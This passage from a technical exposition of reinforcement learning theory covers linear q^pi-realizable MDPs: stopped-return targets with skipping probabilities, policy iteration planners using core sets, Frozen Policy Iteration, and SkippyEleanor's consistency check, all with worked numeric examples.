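is a difference of two nearly linear functions. A process without low-range states is thus a linear MDP, with a misspecification of at most $\eta\,(1+5\sqrt{2d}\,Hd_0/\alpha)$.

### Skipping with a probability

Processes usually do have low-range states, so the target has to skip them. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, skip a state with probability

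$$\omega(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\operatorname{range}_0(s)\le\dfrac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{2d}},\\[2mm]2-\dfrac{2\sqrt{2d}}{\alpha}\operatorname{range}_0(s)&\text{in between},\\[2mm]0&\text{if }\operatorname{range}_0(s)\ge\dfrac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2d}}.\end{cases}$$

Any state with a positive skipping probability has a true range below $\alpha$, because the true range is at most $\sqrt{2d}$ times the approximate one.

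Take a trajectory that starts with the pair $(s_h,a_h)$ and then follows a fixed policy $b$. In recorded data, $b$ is the behavior policy. Let $f$ be any function of states with values between 0 and $H$, usually a value estimate, with $f=0$ after the episode ends. The stopped-return target is the average over all possible stopping points,

$$y=\sum_{\tau=h+1}^{H+1}\big(1-\omega(s_\tau)\big)\prod_{u=h+1}^{\tau-1}\omega(s_u)\,\Big(\sum_{t=h}^{\tau-1}r_t+f(s_\tau)\Big),$$

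where the sum always stops at $H+1$ if it has not stopped before. The learner computes this average exactly from the trajectory and does not need to draw a random stopping point.

Suppose the next three states have skipping probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0. The first reward is 0.2, and the first two of these states give rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. The estimate $f$ is 1.0 in the second state and 0.8 in the third. The sum stops at either of these two with probability 0.5, so

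$$y=0.5\,(0.2+0.3+1.0)+0.5\,(0.2+0.3+0.1+0.8)=1.45 .$$

The skipping probability changes gradually with $\operatorname{range}_0(s)$ because the learner does not know the correct design vectors and has to consider many guesses. The proofs that this works check a finite grid of guesses and extend the conclusion to the guesses in between, which requires similar guesses to give similar targets. A sharp threshold would be simpler and would also produce linear targets if the learner knew the correct vectors, but a tiny change in one vector could move a state from always skipped to never skipped. With the gradual rule, a change of $\delta$ in $\operatorname{range}_0(s)$ changes the skipping probability by at most $2\sqrt{2d}\,\delta/\alpha$. For $d=100$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the probability changes by less than 0.0006. Weisz and colleagues use a similar rule in which the probability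 of stopping rises in proportion to $\operatorname{range}_0(s)$, starting from zero.

### Why the stopped-return target is linear

The mean of a full return under $b$ is $q^b$, which is linear by assumption. The proof in Tkachuk et al. (2024) starts from this fact and adds the effect of stopping one step at a time.

Imagine a rule that never stops before step $t$ and uses the skipping probabilities from step $t$ onward. For $t=H+1$ this gives the full return, and for $t=h+1$ it gives the target $y$. The rules for $t$ and $t+1$ differ only when the sum stops exactly at $s_t$. Given that $s_t=s$, the expected difference between them is

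$$g_t(s)=\big(1-\omega(s)\big)\Big(f(s)-\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\sum_{u=t}^{\tau'-1}r_u+f(s_{\tau'})\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]\Big),$$

where $\tau'$ is the next stopping point after $t$. This is the probability of stopping multiplied by the change that stopping makes. Adding the differences gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]=q^b(s,a)+\sum_{t=h+1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_b[g_t(s_t)\mid s,a].$$

Each $g_t$ is zero in the states that the rule always skips. Elsewhere, the difference in parentheses is at most $2H$ in absolute value, and the skipping rule ensures that $1-\omega(s)\le\sqrt{2d}\,\operatorname{range}_0(s)/\alpha$. Therefore

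$$|g_t(s)|\le\frac{2\sqrt{2d}\,H}{\alpha}\,\operatorname{range}_0(s),$$

so $g_t$ is admissible with $\alpha/(2\sqrt{2d}\,H)$ in place of $\alpha$, and the lemma makes its expected value linear. Summing over at most $H$ steps, the mean of the stopped-return target is linear with

$$\text{weights of norm at most }B\Big(1+\frac{8\sqrt{2d}\,H^2d_0}{\alpha}\Big)\quad\text{and error at most }\eta\Big(1+\frac{10\sqrt{2d}\,H^2d_0}{\alpha}\Big).$$

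The 2024 paper gives these bounds without the factor $\sqrt{2d}$, and the 2025 paper repeats its bound on the norm. The 2024 proof uses $\operatorname{range}(s)\le\sqrt{2d}\,\operatorname{range}_0(s)$ to conclude that the rule always skips states with a range below $\alpha$. The inequality does not imply this, because it bounds $\operatorname{range}_0$ only from below. A state with a range of $\alpha/2$ may also have a $\operatorname{range}_0$ of $\alpha/2$, and the rule would then stop there if $d$ is at least 8. Keeping the factor has little effect on the number of samples, which depends on the norm only through logarithms, but it reduces the amount of misspecification the guarantees allow.

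This result is stronger than Bellman completeness, since $f$ does not have to come from a linear function. It can be a maximum over actions, an estimate clipped to lie between 0 and $H$, or an estimate with an exploration bonus. The target also needs no importance weights, because the rewards come from $b$ only up to the stopping point, and $f$ then represents whichever policy is of interest.

Weisz and colleagues sketch how to rewrite the reduced process as a linear MDP in the strict sense. Because a skip can end at any later step and each step has its own weights, they use a separate block of $d$ features for each step, $dH$ in total. They also add a zero-reward state for episodes that end early.

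### The choice of α

A target that skips states estimates the values of a mixed policy $\pi_\omega$, rather than exactly those of the policy $\pi$ that the learner wants to evaluate. In each state $s$, $\pi_\omega$ acts like $b$ with probability $\omega(s)$ and like $\pi$ otherwise. The 2025 paper by Tkachuk and colleagues proves that the stopped-return target has mean $q^{\pi_\omega}$ if $f(s)$ is the average of $q^{\pi_\omega}(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$.

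The difference in value between the two policies is a sum over steps,

$$v^\pi(s_1)-v^{\pi_\omega}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\omega(s_h)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s_h)-b(a\mid s_h)\big)\,q^{\pi_\omega}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

Without misspecification, each term is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, because $\omega$ is positive only in states whose range is below $\alpha$. Skipping therefore changes the value by at most $H\alpha$, or $H(\alpha+2\eta)$ with misspecification. The value of the best policy that skips is within the same bound of the optimal value. For $H=20$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $H\alpha$ is 1, out of a possible return of 20. The threshold $\alpha$ has to be small in long episodes because small losses add up over the steps.

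When $\alpha$ is very large, the rule skips every state. The target is then the full return of $b$, which is linear when $\eta=0$ but may carry little information about $\pi$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the rule skips only states with range zero and the value lost by skipping disappears, but the bounds on the norm and the error grow like $1/\alpha$.

The growth of the norm does little harm, but the growth of the error is serious. With $d=100$, $H=20$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound on the target's error is about $7\times10^8\,\eta$. Keeping it below 0.05 requires $\eta$ to be at most about $7\times10^{-11}$, so the guarantee applies only to features that are almost exactly right. The bound is this large partly because the proof is general. If a single way of continuing makes the choice of action matter in every high-range state, one pair of policies is enough, and the factors $d_0$ and $\sqrt{2d}$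 disappear.

As $\eta$ shrinks, $\alpha$ can shrink too, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta}$. The error in the target is roughly $K\eta/\alpha$, where $K=10\sqrt{2d}\,H^2d_0$. Skipping adds an error of up to $\alpha$ per step, so the two errors are equal at $\alpha=\sqrt{K\eta}$. Halving both errors requires features that are four times as accurate. The online algorithm of Weisz and colleagues has the same dependence. Its guarantee of a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal assumes a misspecification of order $\varepsilon^2/(d^6H^8)$, up to logarithms.

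## Policy iteration from complete rollouts

A learner that can generate new trajectories for every policy it considers does not need skipping, because under all-policy linear realizability every policy's mean return is linear in the features. The learner can therefore regress on complete returns and never use an estimated value as a target. In each round of policy iteration, it rolls out its current policy from a set of state-action pairs and fits a linear function to the average returns. It then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted return in each state.

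The error of one fit affects later fits only by changing the policy, and the new policy's values are as close to linear as the old one's. The amplification therefore does not multiply from fit to fit, although it can in fitted Q-evaluation.

### A simulator that can start anywhere

Lattimore and colleagues start the rollouts from a core set $\mathcal C$, the state-action pairs in a near-optimal design. In a discounted process they run $k$ iterations, with $m$ rollouts of $n$ steps from each pair, where

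$$k=\frac{\log\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt d}}{1-\gamma},\qquad m=\frac{\log(2k|\mathcal C|/p)}{2\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad n=\frac{\log\frac{1}{\eta(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With probability at least $1-p$, the final policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is then of order $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ from every state. The algorithm makes $kmn|\mathcal C|$ simulator queries, which is of order $d/(\eta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on the number of states.

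The core set contributes a factor of $d$ to the query count. Returns can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so estimating their mean to within $\eta$ takes about $1/(\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ rollouts per pair. The rollout length and the number of iterations each contribute another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In the loss, $\sqrt d$ comes from the regression. Sampling noise and the truncation at $n$ steps each add an error of at most $\eta$ to the averages. The bound for near-optimal designs then limits the prediction error at every pair to

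$$\delta=\eta+3\eta\sqrt{2d}.$$

The two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ come from acting greedily on these predictions. Let $L$ be the largest loss of the current policy $\pi$ over all states, and let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy. In any state, the action of $\pi'$ may be worse than the best one by up to $2\delta$, as measured by $q^\pi$. Repeating such a mistake at every step can make $\pi'$ worse than $\pi$ by up to $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. An exact improvement step would shrink the loss to $\gamma L$, so the new loss $L'$ satisfies

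$$L'\le\gamma L+\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and after }k\text{ iterations}\qquad L\le\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The published proof uses a different argument. Its intermediate bound on the error of $q^{\pi_k}$ is missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but a later step multiplies by an extra $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the order in the theorem is correct.

For $d=100$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.0001$, the loss is at most 0.88 out of a possible return of 10. The prescribed number of queries for 99% confidence is about $4\times10^{17}$, mostly because the learner has to average returns as large as 10 until the error is only 0.0001. That is far too many queries to be practical, so the result is mainly useful for showing how the bounds scale.

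### A simulator that can return only to visited states

Computing a design requires the features of every state-action pair, which a learner with local access does not have. The algorithm of Yin and colleagues builds its core set during the rollouts instead. It starts with pairs at the start state. Let

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal C}\varphi(s,a)\varphi(s,a)^\top,$$

and call a pair well covered if $\varphi(s,a)^\top V^{-1}\varphi(s,a)\le1$. In every state that a rollout reaches, the algorithm checks all actions, which costs no simulator queries. If some pair is poorly covered, the algorithm abandons the rollout, adds the pair to the core set and restarts policy iteration. It can start later rollouts from that pair because it has now visited the state.

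The restarts must end because each new pair more than doubles the determinant of $V$. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant cannot exceed $(\lambda+N/d)^d$ after $N$ additions, so

$$2^N\le\Big(1+\frac{N}{\lambda d}\Big)^d .$$

For $d=100$ and $\lambda=10^{-8}$, this allows about 3,150 pairs, compared with 627 for a near-optimal design. In general, $N$ is of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors.

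If the averages have error at most $\beta$ and the true weights have norm at most $B$, the prediction error at a well-covered pair is at most

$$\eta+\sqrt\lambda\,B+(\eta+\beta)\sqrt N .$$

The loss is again of order $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, but the number of queries grows like $d^2$ instead of $d$, because the algorithm can restart up to $N$ times and repeats the rollouts from up to $N$ pairs after each restart.

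The proof must handle states outside the covered region, where predictions may be arbitrarily wrong. Yin and colleagues compare the algorithm with an imaginary version that receives the true action values for poorly covered state-action pairs. This version's estimates are accurate everywhere, so the usual analysis of policy iteration applies. After the last restart, no rollout reaches a poorly covered pair, so the imaginary version never uses its extra information. If transitions are deterministic, both versions therefore take the same actions from the start state throughout a rollout. A coupling argument, which gives both versions the same random transitions, extends this to random processes. The guarantee covers only the start state, because the learner may never have visited other parts of the process.

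Yin and colleagues also analyze a softer update. It chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(c\sum_j\hat q_j(s,a)\big)$, where the sum runs over all previous estimates and $c$ is a small constant. One bad estimate then changes the policy only slightly, and the loss falls to order $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$. But this update needs many more iterations. With $d=100$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\eta=0.0001$ and two actions, the prescribed number rises from about 71 iterations to about 139 million.

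### Changing an action only when the estimates justify it

Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs*, obtain the smaller loss without the additional iterations. If the estimates are accurate to within $\omega$, their algorithm changes the action in a state only when

$$\hat q(s,\pi(s))+\omega<\max_a\hat q(s,a)-\omega .$$

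Otherwise it keeps the old action. Suppose $\omega=0.2$ and the current action has an estimate of 3.0. An alternative with an estimate of 3.3 does not replace it, because the current action could be worth 3.2 and the alternative only 3.1. An alternative with an estimate of 3.5 replaces the current action, because it is worth at least 3.3.

Every change is now a real improvement, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. This removes the accumulated loss of $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the recursion for greedy updates. An action that the algorithm keeps may still be worse than the best one by up to $4\omega$, which gives

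$$L'\le\gamma L+4\omega .$$

After enough iterations, the loss is at most $5\omega/(1-\gamma)$, where $\omega$ is the estimation error. For $\gamma=0.99$, this multiplies the error by 500, compared with 20,000 for greedy updates. Lattimore and colleagues had believed that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ could not be improved. An earlier method by Scherrer and Lesner also avoided this factor, but only by switching between policies over time. The realizability assumption here covers only policies that do not change with time, so it may not hold for that method.

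The planner of Weisz and colleagues also avoids restarts. It maintains a sequence of policies with successively better guarantees, and each policy has its own set of covered states. When a rollout stays within the covered states, its return is a valid sample for every policy that agrees with the current one on those states. The planner never changes a policy's actions in states covered at that policy's level, so old measurements remain valid as the core set grows. A new state-action pair enters at the lowest level and moves up as the planner measures its value under each policy in turn. Each pair needs only one successful measurement per level, which saves a factor of $d$ in queries.

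The table compares the planners when the accuracy of the rollouts matches $\eta$, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Simulator access | Queries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, greedy updates | any state | $d/(\eta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| Restarts, greedy updates | visited states | $d^2/(\eta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| Restarts, softer updates | visited states | $d/(\eta^4(1-\gamma)^5)$ | $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$ |
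| Levels, confident updates | visited states | $d/(\eta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$ |

No planner can do much better on the loss. Weisz and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a loss of at most $\ell$ can require

$$\exp\Big(\Omega\Big(\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\ell^2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big)$$

queries, even with access to every state. The exponent becomes large once $\ell$ is well below $\eta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$. The query count is also optimal in $d$ and $\eta$ up to logarithms, but its best dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is still open.

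The disadvantage is a more complicated final policy. Each update may keep an earlier action, so the planner has to store the whole sequence of estimates and consult it to choose an action. Choosing an action therefore takes on the order of $d^2/(1-\gamma)$ times as much computation as it does for a policy that is greedy for one weight vector. This factor is 100,000 for $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

Core sets also work for problems with a constraint, where a second kind of reward must reach a required level. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) finds a policy that satisfies the constraint and loses at most $\epsilon$, using on the order of

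$$\frac{d^2(1+U)^3}{(1-\gamma)^{11}\epsilon^3\zeta^3}$$

queries. Here $\zeta$ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint, and $U$ bounds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm saves queries by collecting new rollouts only at intervals, with several policy updates in between.

### Frozen Policy Iteration

When a change of policy makes earlier returns out of date, an online learner cannot replace them. Frozen Policy Iteration, by Ke and colleagues, avoids this problem by recording a return only when all later decisions on the trajectory are final. The method requires deterministic transitions, but rewards and start states may be random.

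The learner keeps a separate dataset for each step of the episode. A pair is covered if $\|\varphi(s,a)\|_{V^{-1}}\le c$, where $V$ is computed from that step's dataset and $c$ is a fixed threshold. In each episode the learner proceeds as follows:

1. In a state with an uncovered action, it takes such an action. In any other state it takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It adds that pair to the step's dataset, together with the return from there to the end, and discards the rest of the trajectory.
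3. Once the dataset covers every action in a state, later predictions for that state use only the records available at that moment. The state's greedy action therefore never changes again, and the state is frozen.

The earlier process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$ shows the order in which this happens. Let $c=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, and suppose the learner breaks ties by going left.

| Episode | Actions in $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_4$ | Rewards | Pair recorded | Return recorded |
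|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left, left | 1, 0, 0 | $s_4$, left | 0 |
| 2 | left, left, right | 1, 0, 1 | $s_4$, right | 1 |
| 3 | left, left, right | 1, 0, 1 | $s_2$, left | 1 |
| 4 | left, left, right | 1, 0, 1 | $s_1$, left | 2 |

After two episodes, the learner has tried both actions in $s_4$ and fixes its choice there to going right. It records a return for $s_2$ only after fixing this choice, and a return for $s_1$ only after recording the one for $s_2$. If it had kept the full return from episode 1, it would have recorded a value of 1 for going left in $s_1$, but the value of that action is 2 once the learner goes right in $s_4$. The policy is optimal after episode 4.

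The learner never visited $s_3$ in these episodes, and the proof shows why this is harmless. All states after a recorded pair on its trajectory are frozen, so the pair's return is valid for every policy that agrees on the frozen states. The predictions for covered pairs are accurate for all these policies and do not change when the policy changes elsewhere. Suppose the optimal policy leads from a covered state to an unexplored one. Since transitions are deterministic, any difference between actions in the unexplored state would appear in full in the value of the covered pair that leads there. For policies that agree on the frozen states, this difference therefore cannot be much larger than the prediction error.

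### Sample counts and regret

Every episode that starts in an uncovered state adds a record to some dataset, and episodes that start in a covered state are already nearly optimal. It is therefore enough to bound the total number of records. The determinant argument for core sets limits each dataset to order $d/c^2$ records, up to logarithms. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, the threshold $c$ must be of order $\epsilon/(H\sqrt{dH})$, because the prediction error is about $c\sqrt{dH}$ and can cause a loss at each of $H$ steps. With $H$ datasets, the number of episodes whose loss exceeds $\epsilon$ is of order

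$$H\cdot\frac{d}{c^2}=\frac{d^2H^4}{\epsilon^2},$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is larger than a constant times $\sqrt d\,H\eta$.

A fixed threshold does not give a good regret bound, because early exploration can be expensive and the final accuracy never improves. The second version of the algorithm uses the thresholds $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ at the same time. At each level it explores only those actions that look nearly optimal at the next coarser level, which limits the cost of trying them. Over $T$ episodes its regret is of order

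$$\sqrt{d^2H^6T}+\sqrt d\,H^2T\eta$$

up to logarithms. For $H=1$ and $\eta=0$ this matches the best possible rate for linear bandits with changing action sets. The dependence on $H$ is less favorable. With $d=10$ and $H=20$, the first term is $80{,}000\sqrt T$, while regret can never exceed $20T$. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound provides no information until $T$ exceeds 16 million.

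Ke and colleagues tested the simpler version on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing an inverted pendulum. It performed better, on average over five runs, than the same algorithm without freezing. To save memory, the implementation stored only the last 20 matrices $V$ for each step, so it followed the freezing rule only approximately. The results suggest that freezing helps on these small tasks, but the experiment did not include other algorithms.

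### Why random transitions break the argument

When transitions are random, a trajectory shows only one of the possible futures of a state-action pair. The states on that trajectory may all be frozen while other states reachable from the pair are not. If the policy later changes in those other states, the pair's value changes and the recorded return becomes out of date.

The recording rule also introduces a selection bias. Suppose a pair leads with equal probability to $x$, which has value 1, or to $y$, which has value 0. The learner has covered $x$ but not $y$. If the episode passes through $x$, the learner records a return of 1 for the pair. If it passes through $y$, the last uncovered step is at $y$ or later, so the learner discards the earlier pair. The recorded returns for the pair average 1 instead of 0.5. A planner with a simulator avoids both problems by repeating rollouts from the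 same pair until none of them reaches an uncovered state.

*Frozen Policy Iteration for MDPs with Stochastic Transitions under Linear Qπ Realizability* (Xia, Qiu and Tong, 2026) extends the method to random transitions. The learner collects data for the last step, freezes the policy in all of that step's states, and then works backward through the earlier steps. When it collects returns for step $h$, the policy is already fixed in every state that could follow, so the returns stay valid and the learner does not need to select trajectories by their outcome.

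The learner now needs some way to reach step $h$ before it has learned what to do at earlier steps. Xia and colleagues assume that it receives a reference policy for this purpose. If the reference policy rarely visits some states, waiting to cover them could take forever, so the learner freezes the step after

$$\frac{2H^2C^*\log(2H/p)}{\epsilon}$$

consecutive episodes without a new record. Here $p$ is the allowed failure probability, and $C^*$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. States that the reference policy rarely reaches are then also rare under the optimal policy, up to the factor $C^*$. For $H=20$, $C^*=10$, $\epsilon=1$ and $p=0.02$, the waiting time is about 61,000 episodes.

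The total number of episodes is of order $d^2H^7C^*/\epsilon^3$. The theorem gives a bound for each start state separately, but the assumption on $C^*$ concerns probabilities averaged over start states, so the argument supports a bound on the average loss. The bound's usefulness depends on the reference policy. Choosing actions at random guarantees only $C^*\le|\mathcal A|^H$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, $|\mathcal A|^H$ is about a million.

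Xia and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can work without the reference policy. The algorithm in Mhammedi's *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (2025) does not need one, but it uses a subroutine for cost-sensitive classification, which can be NP-hard. Online learners can also handle random transitions by detecting which bootstrapped targets the features fail to fit, but the known method requires an intractable search.

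## Detecting unfit regression targets while learning online

An online learner could handle random transitions with stopped-return targets if it were given the set of low-range states. This set isn't available in advance, because a state's range depends on the weight vectors of all policies. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs*, by Weisz, György and Szepesvári, introduces SkippyEleanor, which chooses candidate states to skip and tests the choice on new trajectories. It extends ELEANOR, the optimistic algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, and was the first algorithm to learn online under all-policy realizability from polynomially many samples.

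### One round of the algorithm

For each step of the episode, the learner maintains an ellipsoid that contains the weight vectors of all policies. A guess consists of $d_0$ vectors per step from this ellipsoid, which stand in for the unknown design vectors that determine the approximate range. The learner computes a guessed range for each state from these vectors and skips the state with probability

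$$\omega(s)=\max\Big\{0,\ 1-\frac{\sqrt{2d}\,H}{\varepsilon}\,\widehat{\operatorname{range}}(s)\Big\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. For $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it never skips a state with a guessed range above 0.022. It also never skips the start state. A round then has four steps:

1. The learner chooses a guess and a weight vector for every step together, so that the predicted value of the start state is as large as possible. The weights must stay close to the least-squares fit of the stopped-return targets from earlier rounds.
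2. For each $k$ from 1 to $H$, it runs $n$ episodes. It takes the action with the highest prediction in the first $k$ states that it does not skip. In skipped states, and everywhere after the $k$-th unskipped state, it follows a default policy $\pi_0$ that always takes the first action.
3. It compares the predicted corrections to the targets with the observed ones. If the predictions are much too high, it shrinks one of the ellipsoids, discards the round's trajectories and repeats the round.
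4. Otherwise it keeps the trajectories. If the predictions in this round also had low uncertainty, it returns the policy for $k=H$. If not, it starts the next round.

ELEANOR runs only one policy per round, because its one-step targets need only the next reward. SkippyEleanor needs stretches of $\pi_0$ that start at every step, because the states a later guess will skip are still unknown when it collects a trajectory. These stretches also keep old data valid. The actions after a recorded pair always come from $\pi_0$, so the learner can recompute the targets for any new guess from the same trajectories. Frozen Policy Iteration, by contrast, has to discard most of its returns because the later actions come from a policy that may still change.

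The maximization in the first step makes the predictions optimistic. As long as the ellipsoids contain all policies' weights, the correct guess is one of the candidates, so the largest predicted value is at least $v^*(s_1)-2\varepsilon$, where $v^*$ is the optimal value. This limits the harm from a guess that skips too many states. Skipping moves the target closer to a full return of $\pi_0$, which is linear, and the maximization selects such a guess only if its predicted value is at least as high as that of the correct one. Guesses that overstate the range of some states are more dangerous, because the learner then uses value estimates in states it should have skipped, and the resulting nonlinear targets can inflate the prediction.

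### The consistency check

The check relies on the decomposition that proves stopped-return targets linear. For a pair at step $t$ followed by $\pi_0$, the target is the full return plus one correction for each later state:

$$y=\sum_{u=t}^{H}r_u+\sum_{i=t+1}^{H}g_i,\qquad g_i=\big(1-\omega(s_i)\big)\big(\hat v(s_i)-Y_i\big).$$

Here $Y_i$ is the stopped-return sum from $s_i$ onward if the learner skips $s_i$. The full return has mean $q^{\pi_0}$, which is linear up to $\eta$ by assumption, so any nonlinearity in the target larger than $\eta$ must come from the corrections.

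A mismatch in the number $g_i$ would show that the guess is wrong, but it would not show which direction of the weight space at step $i$ is responsible. The algorithm therefore attaches a direction to each correction. It rescales the coordinates so that the ellipsoid at step $i$ becomes a ball, and takes the unit vector $x_i$ along the largest difference between the feature vectors of two actions in $s_i$. It then replaces the number $g_i$ by the matrix

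$$G_i=g_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

whose trace is $g_i$.

Using data from earlier rounds, the learner regresses every entry of $G_i$ on the features of the pairs that came before step $i$. For each $k$ and each later step $i$, it averages the fit's predictions at the $k$-th unskipped state of the new trajectories, leaving out pairs whose predictions are still very uncertain. It subtracts the average of the matrices it actually observed:

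$$D_{ki}=\text{average predicted }G_i-\text{average observed }G_i .$$

The check finds the largest value of $v^\top D_{ki}v$ over all $k<i$ and all unit vectors $v$. This is the largest eigenvalue among the $H(H-1)/2$ symmetric matrices $D_{ki}$ (45 matrices when $H=10$), so this part of the algorithm is easy to compute.

The check reacts only when the predictions are too high, because the learner only needs to show that its policy is at least as good as predicted. The trace of a $d\times d$ matrix is at most $d$ times its largest eigenvalue, so when that eigenvalue is small, the average predicted correction exceeds the observed one by at most a small amount.

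We can illustrate the check by adding a second feature at step 2 of the earlier process with states $u_1$ to $u_4$. The new feature equals 1 for the second action in $u_3$ and 0 for every other state-action pair. Both actions in $u_3$ are still worth 0.5, so the weights at that step are $(1,0)$ for every policy. A learner that has tried only the first action in $u_3$ has no data on the second weight. Suppose its guess sets this weight to 1, and its optimistic value estimate sets it to 0.4. The guessed range of $u_3$ is then 1, so the learner does not skip $u_3$, and it estimates the state's value as $0.5+0.4=0.9$.

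| Action in $u_1$ | Next state | Full return | Correction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $u_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| second | $u_3$ | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The two actions in $u_1$ have the same feature, so regression has to predict the same correction for both. If earlier rounds contain equal numbers of each, the prediction is 0.2. Suppose the new policy takes the first action in $u_1$. It observes no correction, and

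$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector $(0,1)$ points along the second feature, where the guess is wrong.

If the new policy takes the second action in $u_1$, the observed correction is 0.4, the largest eigenvalue is zero, and the check passes. But in the episodes with $k\ge2$, the learner then tries the second action in $u_3$, which looks better than the first. The return of 0.5 is the learner's first data on the second weight, and it lowers the estimate in the next round.

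### What a failed check proves

A direction is wide if the policies' rescaled weight vectors vary substantially along it, and narrow if they hardly vary. More precisely, the wide directions are those in which the near-optimal design matrix $V=\sum_j\rho_j\theta_j\theta_j^\top$, computed in the rescaled coordinates, has eigenvalues of at least $1/(8d)$. The wide directions are unknown to the learner.

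In the wide directions, the mean of $G_i$ is nearly linear in the earlier features for every guess, right or wrong, because the guessed range there can exceed the true range by at most a limited factor. Let $x$ be the largest rescaled feature difference in a state, and let $x_\parallel$ be its part in the wide directions. Every guessed vector lies in a ball of known radius $R$, so the guessed range is at most $R\|x\|$. The true approximate range is at least $\|x_\parallel\|/\sqrt{8d}$. Projecting $G_i$ onto the wide directions multiplies it by $\|x_\parallel\|/\|x\|$, so the result is at most proportional to $\|x_\parallel\|$ and therefore to the true range. It is therefore admissible, and its expected value is linear up to a small error.

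Regression can consequently predict the wide part of $G_i$ up to statistical error. Let $\xi$ be the bound on that error, so that the projection of $D_{ki}v$ onto the wide directions has length at most $\xi$ for every unit vector $v$. The algorithm reports a failure only if the largest eigenvalue $x_{\max}$ exceeds $W\xi$, where

$$W=7R^2+\tfrac73 .$$

Let $v$ be the corresponding eigenvector. Since $D_{ki}v=x_{\max}v$, the wide part of $v$ has length at most $\xi/x_{\max}<1/W$, so the discrepant direction $v$ is almost entirely narrow.

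This gives a bound that holds for all policies. The wide part of $v$ contributes at most $R/W$ to the inner product of $v$ with any rescaled weight vector $\theta$. For the narrow part, the design guarantees $\theta^\top V^{-1}\theta\le2d$ (with a pseudo-inverse if necessary), and $V$ has eigenvalues below $1/(8d)$ there. Hence

$$|v^\top\theta|\ \le\ \frac RW+\sqrt{2d\cdot\frac1{8d}}\ <\ \frac17+\frac12\ <\ 1 .$$

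Before the failure, the learner knew only that this inner product was at most $R$, which is of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms.

A failed check also shows, with high probability, that the guess was wrong. With the correct guess, every component of $G_i$ is admissible, including the narrow ones, so regression would have predicted all of them accurately. A wrong guess can still pass, but then its predictions agree with the data wherever the current policy leads, which is enough to evaluate that policy.

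### Shrinking the ellipsoid

The ellipsoid at each step contains all $\theta$ with $\theta^\top M\theta\le R^2$, where

$$M=\frac{1}{B^2}I+\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_jv_j^\top .$$

Every policy's weight vector $\theta$ has norm at most $B$. It also satisfies $|v_j^\top\theta|\le1$ for each of the directions $v_1,\dots,v_N$ from past failures, converted back to the original coordinates. Together these bounds give $\theta^\top M\theta\le1+N$. The algorithm sets $R^2=1+d_1$, where $d_1$ is an upper bound on the number of failures at one step. Because $R$ stays fixed while $M$ grows, each failure makes the ellipsoid smaller.

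In the example, each failure along the second feature adds a vector that doubles $M$ in that direction, which narrows the ellipsoid there by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After 27 failures, it would be more than 10,000 times narrower. The largest range that a guess can assign to $u_3$ shrinks as the ellipsoid narrows, until the learner almost always skips the state. The correction excludes no true weight vector, because every policy's second weight is zero.

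The number of failures is limited for the same reason as the size of a core set. Each failure multiplies the determinant of $M$ by at least 1.5. The factor would be exactly 2 for a unit vector in the rescaled coordinates, but the algorithm first removes components of $v$ along directions where the ellipsoid is already extremely thin. This keeps the length of every $v_j$ below some polynomial bound $L$. The determinant can then grow only so far:

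$$1.5^N\le\Big(1+\frac{NL^2B^2}{d}\Big)^d .$$

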